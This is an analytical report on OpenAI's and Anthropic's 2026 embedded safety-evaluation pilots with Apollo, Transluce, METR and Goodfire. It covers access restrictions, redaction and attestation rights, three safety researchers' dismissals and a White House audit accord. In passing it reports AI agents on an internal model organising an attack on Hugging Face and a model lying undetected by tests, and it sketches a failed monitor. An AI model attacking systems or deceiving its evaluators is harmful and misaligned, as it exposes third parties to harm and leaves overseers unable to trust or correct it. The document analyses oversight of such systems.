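Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Its findings may make the models safer, but a firm that helps a developer debug its training runs is close to being one of the builders. Goodfire is not financially desperate, though. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

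The Apollo pilot is large for a review of this kind. If all six people on it work full-time for the planned four months, they will put in 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR spent at Anthropic between August and October.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

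If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first talks to its contact there and can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly if that doesn't work. The committee is further from the managers whose work Transluce is judging, but it still belongs to the organisation under review. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed an outside arbitrator for disputes over redactions, and an arbitrator of that kind would have less reason to protect OpenAI.

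Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

The ban on publishing about internal models is the harder one to defend. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model. If Transluce had been embedded that spring on these terms and had caught the model misbehaving, it could have warned the committee but not the public. OpenAI could already ask to redact details of an unreleased model, which may well be valuable to rivals. The ban also covers conclusions that would be of little use to a rival, such as a finding that OpenAI's tests missed most of an internal model's lies.

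### Attestation and the right to report a refusal

Under Apollo's publication conditions, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

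Attestation has some advantages. It gives the company a chance to correct an engineer who is out of date or has misunderstood another team's work, and a company that confirms a fact in writing will find it hard to deny later. Staff may also speak more freely if they know nobody will publish a stray remark. But OpenAI decides which remarks to confirm, and it has the least reason to confirm the ones that embarrass it.

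Apollo can reduce this problem by reporting that OpenAI declined to attest and explaining how that limits its conclusions. It can do the same for redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. Transluce has similar rights. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected those conclusions.

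Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. If other assessors also adopted it, readers could compare the conditions Apollo had at OpenAI with those METR had at Anthropic. The standard doesn't give assessors any bargaining power to improve their conditions unless they refuse to work under conditions that fall below it.

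### How a bad finding would reach the public

Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor failed for two weeks while staff were using an internal model, and that nobody later checked what the model had done.

OpenAI has a list of employees who may talk to the assessors. If the engineer is not on it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything substantive. Some engineers would drop the matter at that point, but this one carries on. Apollo now knows about the failure but can't yet publish it.

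Apollo would look for the gap in the monitoring records. If its records cover those two weeks, it can establish the failure without relying on the engineer's word. If they don't, Apollo can ask for the missing records or ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said.

Apollo then sends its draft to OpenAI. OpenAI can't remove the failure just because it looks bad. It can ask Apollo to remove details of how the monitor works, what the staff were using the model for and perhaps how many sessions went unchecked, if these are confidential. It may also want time to repair the monitor before Apollo publishes.

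In the best case, the public reads that a monitor failed for two weeks, that nobody reviewed the model's actions and that OpenAI has since fixed the fault. If OpenAI refused to provide either the records or the attestation, the report might state only that Apollo couldn't confirm information relevant to internal use and was therefore less confident that models had not misbehaved there. Readers couldn't tell whether the missing information concerned a two-week failure or something trivial.

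A finding that Apollo makes itself, by running tests or reading transcripts, is much more likely to survive the process. Information that only the staff know is least likely to survive, which is a serious weakness if the auditor Maurice Chiodo is right that access to people matters most.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers were more blunt about the gap between Altman's pledge and the pilots. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks embedded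 auditing will fail if auditors are "hired to do a specific job".

Korbak's distinction matters because an employee can notice a problem outside their own job and follow it up. In May, an internal team at OpenAI came across the message board that agents later used to organise the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor confined to one training run might never have heard about this discovery, but one with access to staff messages could have.

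Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can use the attestation process for things they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

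The lack of standards is a fair excuse for starting small, but a poor one for falling short of "employee-like access", Altman's own phrase. OpenAI also had some guidance by then, since GovAI had recommended in September that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. GovAI wanted the assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models.

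OpenAI's pilots cover alignment well and monitoring in part. None of them focuses mainly on agents' permissions, although excessive access was a large part of what went wrong in July. The pilots are also not continuous. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

Giving the assessors all the access an employee has would also have drawbacks. Staff messages contain personal matters, legal advice and business plans unrelated to safety, and many OpenAI employees presumably can't see everything the assessors want. OpenAI could give the assessors access to Slack channels about monitoring, incidents and training without opening the rest. The company would still choose the channels, but this would be much closer to what Altman promised.

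The dispute had worsened by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, complained that OpenAI was limiting the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine evaluations and internal use as well. It had already said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

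Apollo could make this complaint publicly during the pilot because it had insisted on the right to describe its limits. METR's reviewers had no such right when OpenAI asked them in 2025 to delete a reference to an earlier draft. But the complaint doesn't get Apollo more access, and its strongest remaining option is to withdraw, which would leave nobody doing its part of the work.

### What Anthropic has put in place

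Anthropic seems to have allowed more contact with its staff than OpenAI has. METR has interviewed Anthropic employees, who are also allowed to share confidential information for the investigation of the cyber-test break-ins. These terms are much looser than OpenAI's approved list. Anthropic still restricted what METR could see of its systems and unreleased models.

Amodei's promise about editorial control is harder to judge. If "key findings" means the conclusions of METR's November assessment, Anthropic kept it. But a sceptical reader also needs the evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of that. METR had begun this work a month before the essay, so later agreements will be a better test.

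### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

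The researchers replied in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

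OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It did not say publicly what they had shared or with whom. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo in response to the letter.

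Outsiders can't tell who is right. A researcher can sincerely try to help an investigation and still pass on something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to describe the information, but it could have named the kind of rule the three had broken without revealing that information.

The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to speak freely about safety. This would be a problem even if every dismissal was justified. An engineer who had watched a colleague lose his job over contact with METR, without learning what the colleague had done wrong, would have good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. The approved list may help, because the people on it know that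 OpenAI has agreed to the conversation, but they still need to know which subjects are off limits.

California's whistleblower rules may not protect an engineer who answers questions from an embedded non-profit evaluator, because SB 53 does not list such evaluators among the people to whom staff can report. Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators to that list, or the companies could promise in their agreements not to punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith.

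### The White House accord

The three researchers' letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. OpenAI had already made a related commitment to the government in September, when it was one of six companies to sign an accord on AI safety at the White House. The accord included a pledge on independent audits, and the signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor. It is "morally binding", so a company that misses the date risks embarrassment but not a fine.

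OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. A company might reasonably prefer to be judged against the weaker commitment because it is easier to meet.

Hiring an auditor by the end of the year is also a much smaller step than completing an audit. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January, and Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March. Their reports will come after that, as will any time OpenAI takes to request redactions and fix problems.

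It is debatable whether these pilots are audits. Apollo comes closest, because it will assess four specific claims, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their safeguards. METR will look for failures that nobody has listed in advance, which may be more valuable but is a different exercise. Goodfire will mostly advise OpenAI's researchers. If all of this counts as auditing, a company could satisfy the accord with an arrangement that gives the public very little.

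The companies also choose the auditors, which the pollution trial in Gujarat suggests is a serious weakness. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals show why relying on the companies is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral about the dismissals. But the objection to self-policing doesn't depend on whether OpenAI treated the three researchers unfairly, because OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides what Apollo can see and employs the staff who might report problems to either evaluator.
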